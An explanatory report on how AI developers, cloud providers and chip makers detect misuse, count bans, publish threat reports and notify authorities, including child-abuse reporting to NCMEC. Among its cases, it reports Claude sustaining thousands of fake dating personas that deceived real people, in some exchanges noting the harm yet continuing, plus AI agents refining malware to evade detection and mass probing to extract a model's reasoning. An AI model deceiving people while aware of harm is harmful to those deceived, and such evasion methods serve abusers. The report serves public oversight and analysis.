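# What AI Developers, Cloud Providers and Chip Makers Disclose About Preventing Abuse and Notifying Authorities

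## What do disclosure and notification mean, and who can see abuse?

Most uses of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on three kinds of company. AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train models and offer them to the public or other businesses. Cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, rent out computing power over the internet and often offer other companies' models too. Chip makers, such as Nvidia, design or sell the processors that developers use to train and run models. All three kinds of company have some customers who abuse their products. Abuse, also called misuse, means using a product in a way that breaks the law or the company's rules and can harm other people.

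All three also publish something about how they prevent abuse, and all three sometimes pass information to the police or a government. How much they should pass on became a public question in 2026, when OpenAI apologised for not telling the police about a ChatGPT user it had banned, who later became the suspect in a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. But a company can report only what it can see, and developers, cloud providers and chip makers see very different things.

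### What each company can see

A developer hosts its model when it runs the model on machines it controls and lets customers reach it over the internet. It then receives every prompt (whatever the user types or uploads) and every output, which gives it a fuller view than anyone else in the business. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process that starts with automated systems that scan content and behaviour. They include classifiers, which sort text into categories, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. When one of these systems flags an account, trained staff read the exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. This is OpenAI's own account of its practice, and it does not show how many conversations the staff read.

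Reading a user's messages does not establish what the user intends, since people also write about violence for fiction, for history or out of fear. It also does not establish who the user is. Developers have begun to adopt banking's know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is before or while serving them. Anthropic now asks some users of its chatbot Claude for government ID, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026).

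A cloud provider that rents out bare machines is in roughly the opposite position. It knows a good deal about the customer and rather little about what the customer is doing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, used interviews with providers and the providers' own privacy policies to work out what such companies collect. In simplified form, they found this:

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
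|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Hardware ordered and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly, if at all |
| Power use and network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The customer's code and data | No; providers typically cannot inspect them | Does not arise |

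A provider can probably tell from the information in the middle rows when a workload (a job that a customer runs on the rented machines) is training a very large model or running one at scale. It cannot tell what data the model was trained on without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues were considering the biggest training runs, which stood out in 2024 because they used tens of thousands of chips. A criminal who rents eight chips for a weekend does not stand out.

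When a cloud provider hosts another company's model, prompts pass through the cloud provider's systems, and the developer may see none of them, even if it has an elaborate detection programme of its own. AWS sells access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others through Bedrock. It monitors for abuse itself and gives those developers no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores for up to 30 days any traffic that a classifier flags. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it generally stores all traffic for that long, and its staff may read what the classifier flags. Microsoft likewise does not share prompts to OpenAI models on Azure with OpenAI. It lets approved customers switch off both storage for abuse monitoring and human review, although automated checks may continue.

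Chip makers are the least able to see abuse. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told US senators in December 2026 that Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centres and cloud providers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026). In its *2026 Annual Report*, Nvidia distinguishes direct customers, who buy from it, from indirect customers, who buy through them. Two direct customers brought in 36% of its revenue in fiscal year 2026. So Nvidia deals closely with a few very large buyers and has to infer much about everyone further down the chain, whereas a cloud provider would have a billing record for its customers. Nvidia breaks down revenue by where the customer has its headquarters, and warns that the end customer may be somewhere else. For data-centre sales to companies headquartered in Taiwan, it estimates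 that 76% of the revenue traces to end customers in the United States and Europe.

Chip makers can see even less of what happens to a chip after the sale. Nvidia states that its AI chips contain no hardware tracking technology. It offers monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, but the data centre operator has to install it, and Nvidia limits what it collects to machine data such as temperature, power use and errors. Chips can also be checked by inspecting data centres. Huang told the senators that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, in June 2025 after inspections of its data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Huang recalling an impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". The concern was diversion, the movement of chips to a buyer or country that export rules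 forbid. Chip makers are better placed to notice diversion than any other form of abuse.

### Firms with several roles, and models with no host

Some companies belong to more than one of the three groups. Google trains the Gemini models, runs a cloud business and designs its own AI chips, and Amazon also works in all three areas. Besides making chips, Nvidia operates a cloud service, DGX Cloud, and releases its own AI models under the names Nemotron and Cosmos.

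What a firm can see depends on the product, so a firm with more roles does not always see more. When customers run their own adapted versions of Amazon's Nova models on one of its cloud services, the abuse checks are fully automatic and no employee reads the prompts or outputs, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. Amazon's staff can therefore see more of what people do with certain Anthropic models than with these versions of its own. Readers of Amazon's statements about reviewing prompts need to know which service each statement covers.

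Developers that publish a model's weights cannot see how other people use their copies. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model. Once they are published, anyone can download them and run the model on a private machine without sending prompts to the developer, which cannot ban these users. The developer also cannot easily track the copies, because other people alter them and upload the results. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, holds more than two million of them, and research reviewed in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that the dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked.

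That leaves the precautions a developer takes before release, such as removing sexual images from the training data. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of AI-generated sexual imagery of people without their consent, found that developers of open-weight video models publish very little about their safeguards against it. The researchers wrote to all ten developers in their sample and got one brief reply.

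If someone runs an open-weight model on a cloud service, the cloud provider may be the only company able to monitor its use, and it may choose not to. AWS stores flagged traffic from OpenAI's other models for 30 days but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

### Telling the public and telling an authority

Disclosure is information that a company makes public about its own rules, practices or record. Notification is information that it gives to an authority, whether or not the public learns of it. A company can do either without the other. For example, a call to the police is notification, but a statement on the company's website about when it makes such calls is disclosure, and is evidence only of what the company says it does.

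The most familiar sort of notification is the answer to a government request, in which an authority demands data about a user on terms set mostly by law. OpenAI (2026) requires US agencies to produce a subpoena, court order or warrant before it hands over account details, and a warrant or its equivalent before it hands over the content of conversations. It tells the user first, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. The company can also make an emergency disclosure, which means disclosing data without a warrant because someone's life or physical safety is at risk. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

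Some laws require companies to report abuse without being asked. The standard example is child sexual abuse material, which US law requires online services to report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they become aware of it. NCMEC is a non-profit clearing house that passes reports on to the police. Anthropic sent it 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Companies must report the material they find under this law, but they have considerable discretion over how hard they look for it.

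A proactive referral is a company's decision to tell the police or another authority about a user without being asked. OpenAI's published test is whether conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Companies have the most discretion here because they both write and apply the test. Unless a company publishes a count, outsiders have no good way to learn how often it makes these referrals.

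Companies also report on themselves. A developer may have to tell a government that it is training an unusually powerful model, or file an incident report, which is a notice that its AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm. The US government asked for notices about large training runs under Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Nvidia has warned investors that rules tied to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI could require it to notify the European Commission about parts of its risk procedures. Such reports raise few of the user privacy concerns that complicate every referral to the police, but a company may hold back because it wants to keep its own failures quiet.

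### Where companies publish their answers

This information is spread across several documents. The usage policy lists what customers may not do, and a company relies on it when it bans someone. OpenAI's prohibits threats, weapons development, illicit activity and attempts to get round its safeguards, among other things. The privacy policy explains what data the company collects and who it may share it with. In the version recorded in March 2026 by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to such documents, OpenAI reserved the right to share personal data without notice if it believes in good faith that the law or someone's safety makes this necessary. Neither policy shows how the company has applied it in actual cases.

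Transparency reports are periodic publications of counts. Anthropic's first report counted banned accounts, appeals, successful appeals, reports to NCMEC and government requests. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but this is not a count of dangerous users, because Anthropic bans people for using Claude from an unsupported country as well as for fraud or threats. Threat reports describe particular abusers the company found and what it did about them, often in some detail, but the company chooses which cases to include.

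A safety framework is more about the model than the user. Developers use it to state which dangerous capabilities they watch for, such as help with building biological weapons, and what they will do when those capabilities appear. The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026).

These five kinds of document fit developers better than they fit cloud providers or chip makers. Cloud providers put much of the relevant detail in product documentation, which is read mainly by engineers. Nvidia's figures on where its chips end up are in a note to its financial statements.

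### An invented example

Suppose a group of fraudsters runs a fake investment scheme. They use a hosted chatbot to write to victims in six languages. They rent cloud machines to host the scheme's website and run an open-weight model that clones voices. As the scheme grows, they buy a server with eight AI chips from a reseller and move the voice cloning onto it.

The chatbot's developer has the best chance of noticing the scam. A user asks for forty versions of the same sales pitch, then for a soothing reply to a man who wants his savings back. A classifier flags the account, a reviewer reads the exchange, and the company bans the account and others on the same payment card. The company counts these bans in the total it publishes in its next transparency report. If the scheme is unusual enough, a threat report may also describe it.

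The police may not hear of the fraud. No general US statute requires an AI developer to report fraud in the way that banks must report suspicious transactions, and fraud does not obviously meet the referral test that OpenAI wrote with violence in mind. The developer may refer the case anyway. If it does not, the prompts stay with the developer until an investigator brings a warrant, and they may be deleted before then. OpenAI will preserve data for 90 days when an agency asks, and warns that it may not keep the records without such a request.

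The cloud provider sees a new customer, a card number, some IP addresses and a few hours of chip use a day. To the provider, voice cloning looks much like running any other model. The first real sign of trouble will probably be a complaint about the website from a victim's bank. The provider can then close the account, and it may or may not publish a count of such complaints. If subpoenaed, it can give the police a name and a card number, but a stolen card would identify only its owner, who is another victim. If the fraudsters had used the chatbot through this provider's own model service, the provider would be the one with access to the prompts, and the developer might never have known that the group existed.

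The chip maker sold the eight chips months earlier to a server manufacturer, as part of a far larger order. It doesn't have the buyer's name and address, which the reseller holds, and the fraudsters are unlikely to install its monitoring software. If the server never left the country, nobody has broken an export rule, so even a diligent search for diversion would find nothing to report. The sale appears only as part of the chip maker's revenue from the manufacturer's home country. If the reseller had instead shipped the server to China, which requires a licence from the US government, the chip maker would have good reason to ask questions and might have something to tell the US authorities, but the chatbot's developer would have seen nothing new.

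## What do AI developers publish about preventing abuse?

OpenAI and Anthropic describe much the same process for preventing abuse. They set rules, train their models to refuse requests that break those rules, run classifiers over what people type, and employ staff who can ban users. Both explain these steps in some detail but publish very few numbers on how well they work. They also publish threat reports, which are much more vivid but hard to generalise from.

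### From the rules to the ban

AI developers' rules against misuse are easy to find. Google has a Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, Microsoft has a code of conduct for its AI services, and xAI has an acceptable use policy. Meta includes a list of forbidden uses with the licence for its Llama models. None of these documents shows how often the company enforces its rules.

A company may also ban users under a rule that has little to do with why it was worried about them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes researchers who used Claude to catalogue venoms and redesign toxins for state-backed programmes. The work could lead to painkillers or to weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from unsupported regions, so its statistics presumably count them with users whose only violation was their location.

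The next safeguard is the model itself, which Anthropic and OpenAI both train to refuse harmful requests. Claude learns this from a written "constitution" of ethical principles and from people who review its answers during training, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). OpenAI sometimes publishes examples of refusals. For example, ChatGPT would not write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

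Anthropic has disclosed a large failure to prevent abuse, in which a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 real people. Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled, because the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. In a few exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued. Neither company gives a refusal rate for its example.

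Users do not always know when a safeguard has affected their request. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to tell them when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI run classifiers alongside their models to detect abuse. Anthropic's are versions of Claude with special instructions or extra training, and several can run at once, each for a different kind of abuse. OpenAI's assess text, images and audio in real time, according to the company's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). Neither description gives the share of abuse that the classifiers miss or the share of innocent use that they flag, so it is hard to judge how well they work.

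Anthropic says it designed its biological classifier to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The toxin research was about new compounds, so the classifier let most of it through, which Anthropic says was by design. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages about bird flu with two of Anthropic's weakest models, which have lighter safeguards. Anthropic believes the models' help was mostly clerical.

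Staff then review some of what the classifiers flag. Much of the activity that OpenAI investigates falls into a "gray zone" where the same prompts could be innocent or abusive, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Some services operate under zero data retention, meaning the developer does not keep the prompts, so staff have nothing to review. Anthropic found a platform for life scientists, in countries Anthropic does not serve, that used such a service to hide what its users were asking.

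Anthropic also warns users whose prompts seem to break its rules. For businesses that build Claude into their own software, the warnings depend on how much abuse occurs across the whole account, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. That seems sensible for a business with thousands of customers, a few of whom will misbehave, but Anthropic does not give the threshold. A banned user can appeal by logging in to the banned account and filling in a form. OpenAI's 2025 outline of its safety measures does not mention warnings or appeals.

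### Counting bans

Anthropic has published counts of bans and appeals since *Platform Security* (2025), most recently in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It does not break them down by product. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign against wrongful bans, which copied them from Anthropic's site.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals granted | Share of appeals granted |
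|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the latest period, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic does not explain either change. It may have caught more abuse, gained more users or become more likely to ban people who had done nothing wrong.

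Anthropic may also have changed which bans it counts. In August 2025, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gave breaches of the usage policy as the ground for bans. By January 2026, *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) also listed breaches of the terms of service and of the supported-region policy. Anthropic may only have been describing the same practice more fully, but if it had started to include bans that it previously left out, the early and late figures would not be comparable.

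The 42,000 successful appeals are best treated as a rough minimum for the number of mistaken bans. The share of appeals that succeed doesn't show how often bans are mistaken, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans in the first half of 2026. Fraudsters with many fake accounts have little reason to appeal, and innocent users may give up and switch to a competitor.

An invented example shows how little a total reveals. Suppose two developers each ban 100,000 accounts in six months:

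| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 100 million |
| Bans | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Bans for fraud | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Bans for using an unsupported region | 95,000 | 0 |
| Share of bans that are mistaken | 2% | 20% |
| Fraudsters correctly banned | 4,900 | 80,000 |
| Users wrongly banned | 2,000 | 20,000 |

B has removed about sixteen times as many fraudsters as A. But A has removed about six times as many relative to its number of users, and it has wronged far fewer people. Someone who saw only the two totals would think the companies had done equally well. Even the full table omits the fraudsters neither company caught.

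Anthropic's page doesn't give the number of users, the breakdown of reasons or the error rate. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives even less. It has counts of government requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but none of bans or appeals. It also links to annual reports under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Anthropic files these too, but its report for May to December 2025 covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law. Anthropic says the EU's template does not always suit a service like Claude.

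### Banned users who return

People whose accounts are banned can often open new ones. Anthropic reported that after it banned the accounts behind the life scientists' platform in May 2026, the operator was back within days. Within weeks, Anthropic said, the operator was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and its customers were still reaching Claude through other companies.

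Anthropic has tried to make it harder for banned users to return. It looks for the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts so that it can ban the accounts together. It can also demand proof of identity when it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from a country such as China, Russia or Iran. Large organisations can still continue after many bans. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Alibaba lost a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

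OpenAI is less specific. It writes in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) that it "took steps" to make it harder for a Cambodian scam network to regain access, but doesn't describe them. It has admitted that at least one operation returned. *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian propaganda operation that came back to ChatGPT a year after OpenAI exposed it. Neither company states in these reports how often banned users return, although a ban is worth much less if the user is back after four days.

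### Chinese developers and open weights

Developers that publish a model's weights cannot watch or ban the people who run private copies, and those people can retrain the model to stop refusing. The licence may also place no restrictions on how the model is used. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence with no such restrictions.

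OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and that the people behind the wider effort were running AI models, mostly Chinese, on their own machines. The refusal and OpenAI's ban of the user worked as intended, but they seem to have made little difference.

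Customers of hosted Chinese models may not know whose model is answering. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, of secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and saving the answers to train their own models. Anthropic received surveillance footage of a targeted individual this way, after someone it thinks probably had ties to the Chinese military asked what seemed to be Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse the footage.

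Anthropic competes with both companies and bases the accusation on its own records and investigation. If the accusation is true, a Chinese developer's published rules do not reliably show who examines a prompt. Anthropic adds that feeding customers' conversations into Claude probably broke the developers' terms of service.

### What threat reports contain

OpenAI has published threat reports since early 2024. It released collections of cases in February, June and October 2025 and again in February 2026. Since then it has moved towards shorter reports on one or two operations each, publishing four between June and October 2026. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025, and one of more than 140 pages in September 2026. Between the last two, it published a separate disclosure about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

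Google and Microsoft also publish threat research. Google released a tracker of hostile distillation attempts in 2026. In July, Microsoft's threat intelligence team described a method of theft called CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic reported in September that a group using this method, a group it links to Russian espionage, had used AI at every stage of its work. In the attacks Anthropic investigated, hackers tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to send guests' traffic to their own servers, which then offered the guests malware. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, and rebuilt any malware that those products could detect.

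Anthropic says it chooses "the most notable and novel" cases rather than typical misuse. The PDF edition has forty pages on influence operations and four on scams and fraud, but this difference reflects novelty more than how common each kind of abuse is.

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have served military purposes. Because this search is closer to a survey, it gives a better idea of how common worrying research is than the five biological cases that Anthropic describes at length.

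OpenAI's February 2026 report covers seven cases: two scams, four covert influence operations and one apparent attempt to recruit Americans as sources. Only OpenAI can see some of the evidence. For example, members of a Cambodian romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The scammers' messages suggested that they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either claim.

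Outsiders can check the rest. One Russian operation placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norway's national research database or the university's library, both of which anyone can search. In another case, fake law firms offered to recover fraud victims' money, and the FBI had issued a public alert about the scam.

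OpenAI's August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), describes a single case in which ChatGPT users in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and favoured Russia. OpenAI examined 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. It rated the campaign's reach as limited and said it could not establish how the operators in Russia were connected to a few people in Israel who had apparently represented the institute.

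A journalist's follow-up article, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), reports that the institute rejected OpenAI's version of events and that one of the institute's listed authors had not known it was using her name. Her statement supports OpenAI's claim that the institute misused academics' names, but it does not help establish who ran the accounts, so readers still have to trust OpenAI on that point.

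The companies are vaguer about whom they told. OpenAI's August report does not mention telling partners or authorities. In July, OpenAI said it had shared information about the Cambodian scam network with "industry partners and relevant authorities". Anthropic says it informed authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", and told governments and the affected AI companies about the life scientists' platform. None of these statements identifies the authorities or shows whether they acted.

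### Should companies publish threat reports?

The main argument for publishing is that abusers rarely use only one company's products, so one company's discovery can protect the others. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other developers' models for images and suggested replies. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp, and the Godsin case after one from WhatsApp's owner, Meta.

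However, companies seem to have shared these leads privately, and they could keep doing so without publishing anything. A public report mainly helps people outside those channels. Anthropic lists web domains and network addresses from the dating operation, which small security teams can block. It also names some of the apps, so their users can find out who they have been talking to.

Companies sometimes leave out the details that would help most. OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, described an Iranian campaign that used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications. OpenAI did not name the publications (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*), so their readers have no easy way of knowing that the campaign was aimed at them.

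Critics object that companies pick cases that suit them. OpenAI's June 2026 report, for example, describes Chinese accounts that criticised American data centres, which OpenAI needs, and a related network that spread false claims about OpenAI itself. OpenAI judged that most of the posts got little or no response, and PC Gamer wrote in the headline of *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* that the operation "achieved basically nothing". OpenAI acknowledged that the debate over data centres was legitimate, but a report like this can still make ordinary opponents look like dupes of the Chinese government.

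Anthropic's report also contains passages that serve the company's interests. In it, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese competitors of copying Claude, and says that one of them gave up on its best generally available model because the safeguards were too strong. But Anthropic also included unflattering cases, such as the dating apps, the operator who returned within days, and the customer of an unauthorised reseller who used Claude to draft a grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour, without any classifier blocking it. Because companies choose which cases to publish, these reports are nearly useless for judging how common abuse is, but that selection is a weaker reason to doubt that a particular case happened.

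A related complaint, which is fair for some cases but not others, is that nobody can check the claims. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a social media user who dismissed Anthropic's September report as "more stuff that cannot be verified", and notes accusations that AI companies spread panic to show off how powerful their models are. Anyone can look up a copied article, but only Anthropic has the grant application that its classifier blocked, and Anthropic did not name the military institute where the research was to take place.

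Abusers can also learn from the reports. Anthropic disclosed in its report that its weakest models have lighter safeguards and that signs of resale can trigger an identity check. Both facts are useful to someone planning to evade its safeguards. But abusers already learn a great deal by trial and error. One Chinese developer sent Claude more than twelve thousand requests, each testing a different way to extract its reasoning, and then used the successful methods on a larger scale. An abuser that persistent probably gains little from a report published months later, though a less capable one might gain more.

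Companies can reduce this risk by publishing some details and sending others only to those who can act on them. With the dating apps, for example, Anthropic told the public that the studio had hidden features from app-store reviewers, and gave Apple and Google the publishers' identities and further details of the method.

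## What do companies publish about child abuse reports and government requests for data?

Companies choose which cases to describe in a threat report, but their counts of child abuse reports and of government requests for data should include every report and request.

### The duty to report

Section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires companies to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to NCMEC's CyberTipline. A company must report as soon as reasonably possible once it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an offence. Since May 2024, the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. Companies may report CSAM offences that seem to be planned or imminent, but do not have to.

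A company decides how hard to look for abuse and has "sole discretion" over what its reports contain. A report may include the user's email and IP addresses, a location, the time of the upload, the image and the whole conversation, or almost none of this. NCMEC makes every report available to police in the United States or abroad. About 77% of the reports it received in 2025 concerned uploads by users outside the United States, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

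A company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report, and up to $1 million after that. Before 2024 the limits were $150,000 and $300,000, according to the U.S. Code's amendment history. These fines give a company in doubt a good legal reason to file a report, but the section sets no fine for a useless one, so the company has little legal reason to make it informative.

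### What the companies counted

OpenAI's child exploitation reports have risen sharply. The figures for early 2024 come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, and the total for late 2025 comes from No AI Lockout, which copied it from OpenAI's site. The other figures come directly from OpenAI.

| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
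| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| July–December 2025 | 107,817 | – |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

OpenAI's child abuse reports rose 79-fold from the first half of 2024 to the first half of 2025, but the pieces of content in them rose only 23-fold. The average report covered more than three pieces in early 2024 and about one a year later. At the earlier ratio, OpenAI would have filed about 22,000 reports in early 2025 instead of 75,000. The content figure includes repeats, because OpenAI counts an image again when it appears in another account. The report figure includes supplements that OpenAI sends when it learns more about an especially serious case.

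Other companies' latest counts cover different periods and very different products:

| Company | Period | Reports | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 126,597 | Uploads and requests by users |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | 15,079 | Uploads to its own services |
| xAI | 2026, to about June | Over 127,000 | Its AI services |
| Amazon | 2025 | 1,120,171, later cut to 26,500 | Scans of AI training data |
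| Meta | 2025 | Nearly 11 million | Mostly its social networks |

The xAI and Meta figures come from two Senate Judiciary Committee press releases, *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire* and *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft run social networks, email or file storage as well as chatbots, so their totals reveal little about their AI products. According to TechStory, Google publishes its number of reports but often not the share that relates to AI.

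### Why more reports need not mean more abuse

The number of cases a company reports rises when more people upload files, even if the share of abusers among them stays the same, and when the company gets better at detecting abuse. Anthropic found 12,614 of its 15,079 cases through hash-matching and another 2,018 with a classifier that detects new images. Without that classifier, it would have reported about 13% fewer cases from the same users.

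Changes in the law can have a much bigger effect. In December 2020, an EU privacy rule barred platforms from voluntarily scanning for CSAM, and reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% until the EU granted an exemption, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. Abuse itself is unlikely to have fallen by that much and then rebounded. The exemption expired in April 2026, so a fall in European reports this year would not be good evidence of a fall in abuse.

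By contrast, the number of child sex trafficking reports that online platforms sent NCMEC rose from 8,480 in 2023, before the law required such reports, to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the increase to the new legal requirement.

Even a clerical change can affect how many reports a company files. Discord, a chat service, told the Senate committee that it would combine reports into 12-hour batches to avoid duplicates. That should help the police, and it will lower Discord's count.

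### Amazon's million reports

Amazon and its subsidiaries made 64,195 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in 2024, according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026). In 2025 they made 1,120,171. Amazon attributes 1,098,047 of these to images and videos from the public web, which it scanned and removed before training its AI models. Staff later reviewed these reports, confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and found that the other 99.6% were false positives. Amazon retracted those 1,093,671 reports, which left 26,500 confirmed reports from the whole company.

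Amazon had scanned billions of files, so even a tiny error rate produced a huge number of reports. If it scanned two billion, its software wrongly flagged about one file in 1,800. Amazon had deliberately set the software to flag too much, which makes sense for cleaning training data, where throwing out an innocent holiday photo does almost no harm. But Amazon also reported everything it removed, and flagging too much makes much less sense when NCMEC and the police have to handle the reports.

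The police could not use the genuine reports either. According to the Senate committee, none of the 1.1 million was actionable, because Amazon gave no location or suspect. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would lack the necessary information. The lack of suspects is understandable, since an image copied from the web does not come with a user account. But Amazon could have supplied the web address, which NCMEC can use to get an image taken down. Amazon has now done so for the confirmed files.

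The reports also misled the public about AI-generated abuse. The CyberTipline's form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for different reasons. In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, in an article about a flood of AI-generated images. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them and said that none involved AI-generated material. In a January 2026 open letter, *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn blamed both the form and Amazon for the misunderstanding. NCMEC replied that it was redesigning its systems, but that companies would still decide how much to tell it. It also said it had only just learned about the false positives.

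NCMEC has since broken down the 1.5 million AI-related reports it received in 2025:

| Connection with AI | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with no usable information | 1.1 million |
| Users who altered CSAM files with AI tools, without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Too little information to tell | Over 133,000 |
| Users who tried to generate CSAM from an uploaded image and a prompt | Over 30,000 |
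| CSAM that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | Over 3,000 |

Fewer than one in 200 of these reports clearly concerned someone who had made or possessed AI-generated CSAM. The true share could be much higher, because many reports contained too little information to classify. The 145,000 figure is also somewhat ambiguous, because the Senate committee's summary describes those users as using AI to "engage with or alter" a file, which might include people who uploaded an image and changed nothing.

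### Are the reports any use to the police?

Report quality was a problem well before the surge in reports from Amazon. In April 2024, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory described police forces that received far more CyberTipline reports than they could investigate. Officers often could not tell from a report whether investigating it would lead to a child in danger.

In 2025, more than 10% of industry reports still contained too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had happened. NCMEC named a dozen companies that left out this information in more than half of their reports. Four of them were AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, xAI, Invoke AI and Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbot. Over 90% of xAI's reports were unusable at first. NCMEC staff visited the company's headquarters and eventually appealed to its affiliate X Corp. xAI then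 resubmitted all its past reports with more details about the users.

In April 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into how eight companies report child abuse. By August, NCMEC had reported significant improvements at all eight, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon's staff now check web images before the company reports them. Reports from xAI now include key subscriber details and, where relevant, the prompt a user typed to generate an image.

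The committee and NCMEC both credit the committee's chairman with the progress in reporting, but some of it came earlier. xAI resubmitted its old reports after pressure from NCMEC, and NCMEC had noticed better reports from xAI and Amazon in the first months of 2026. The committee's summary does not include the share of reports that police can now use, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

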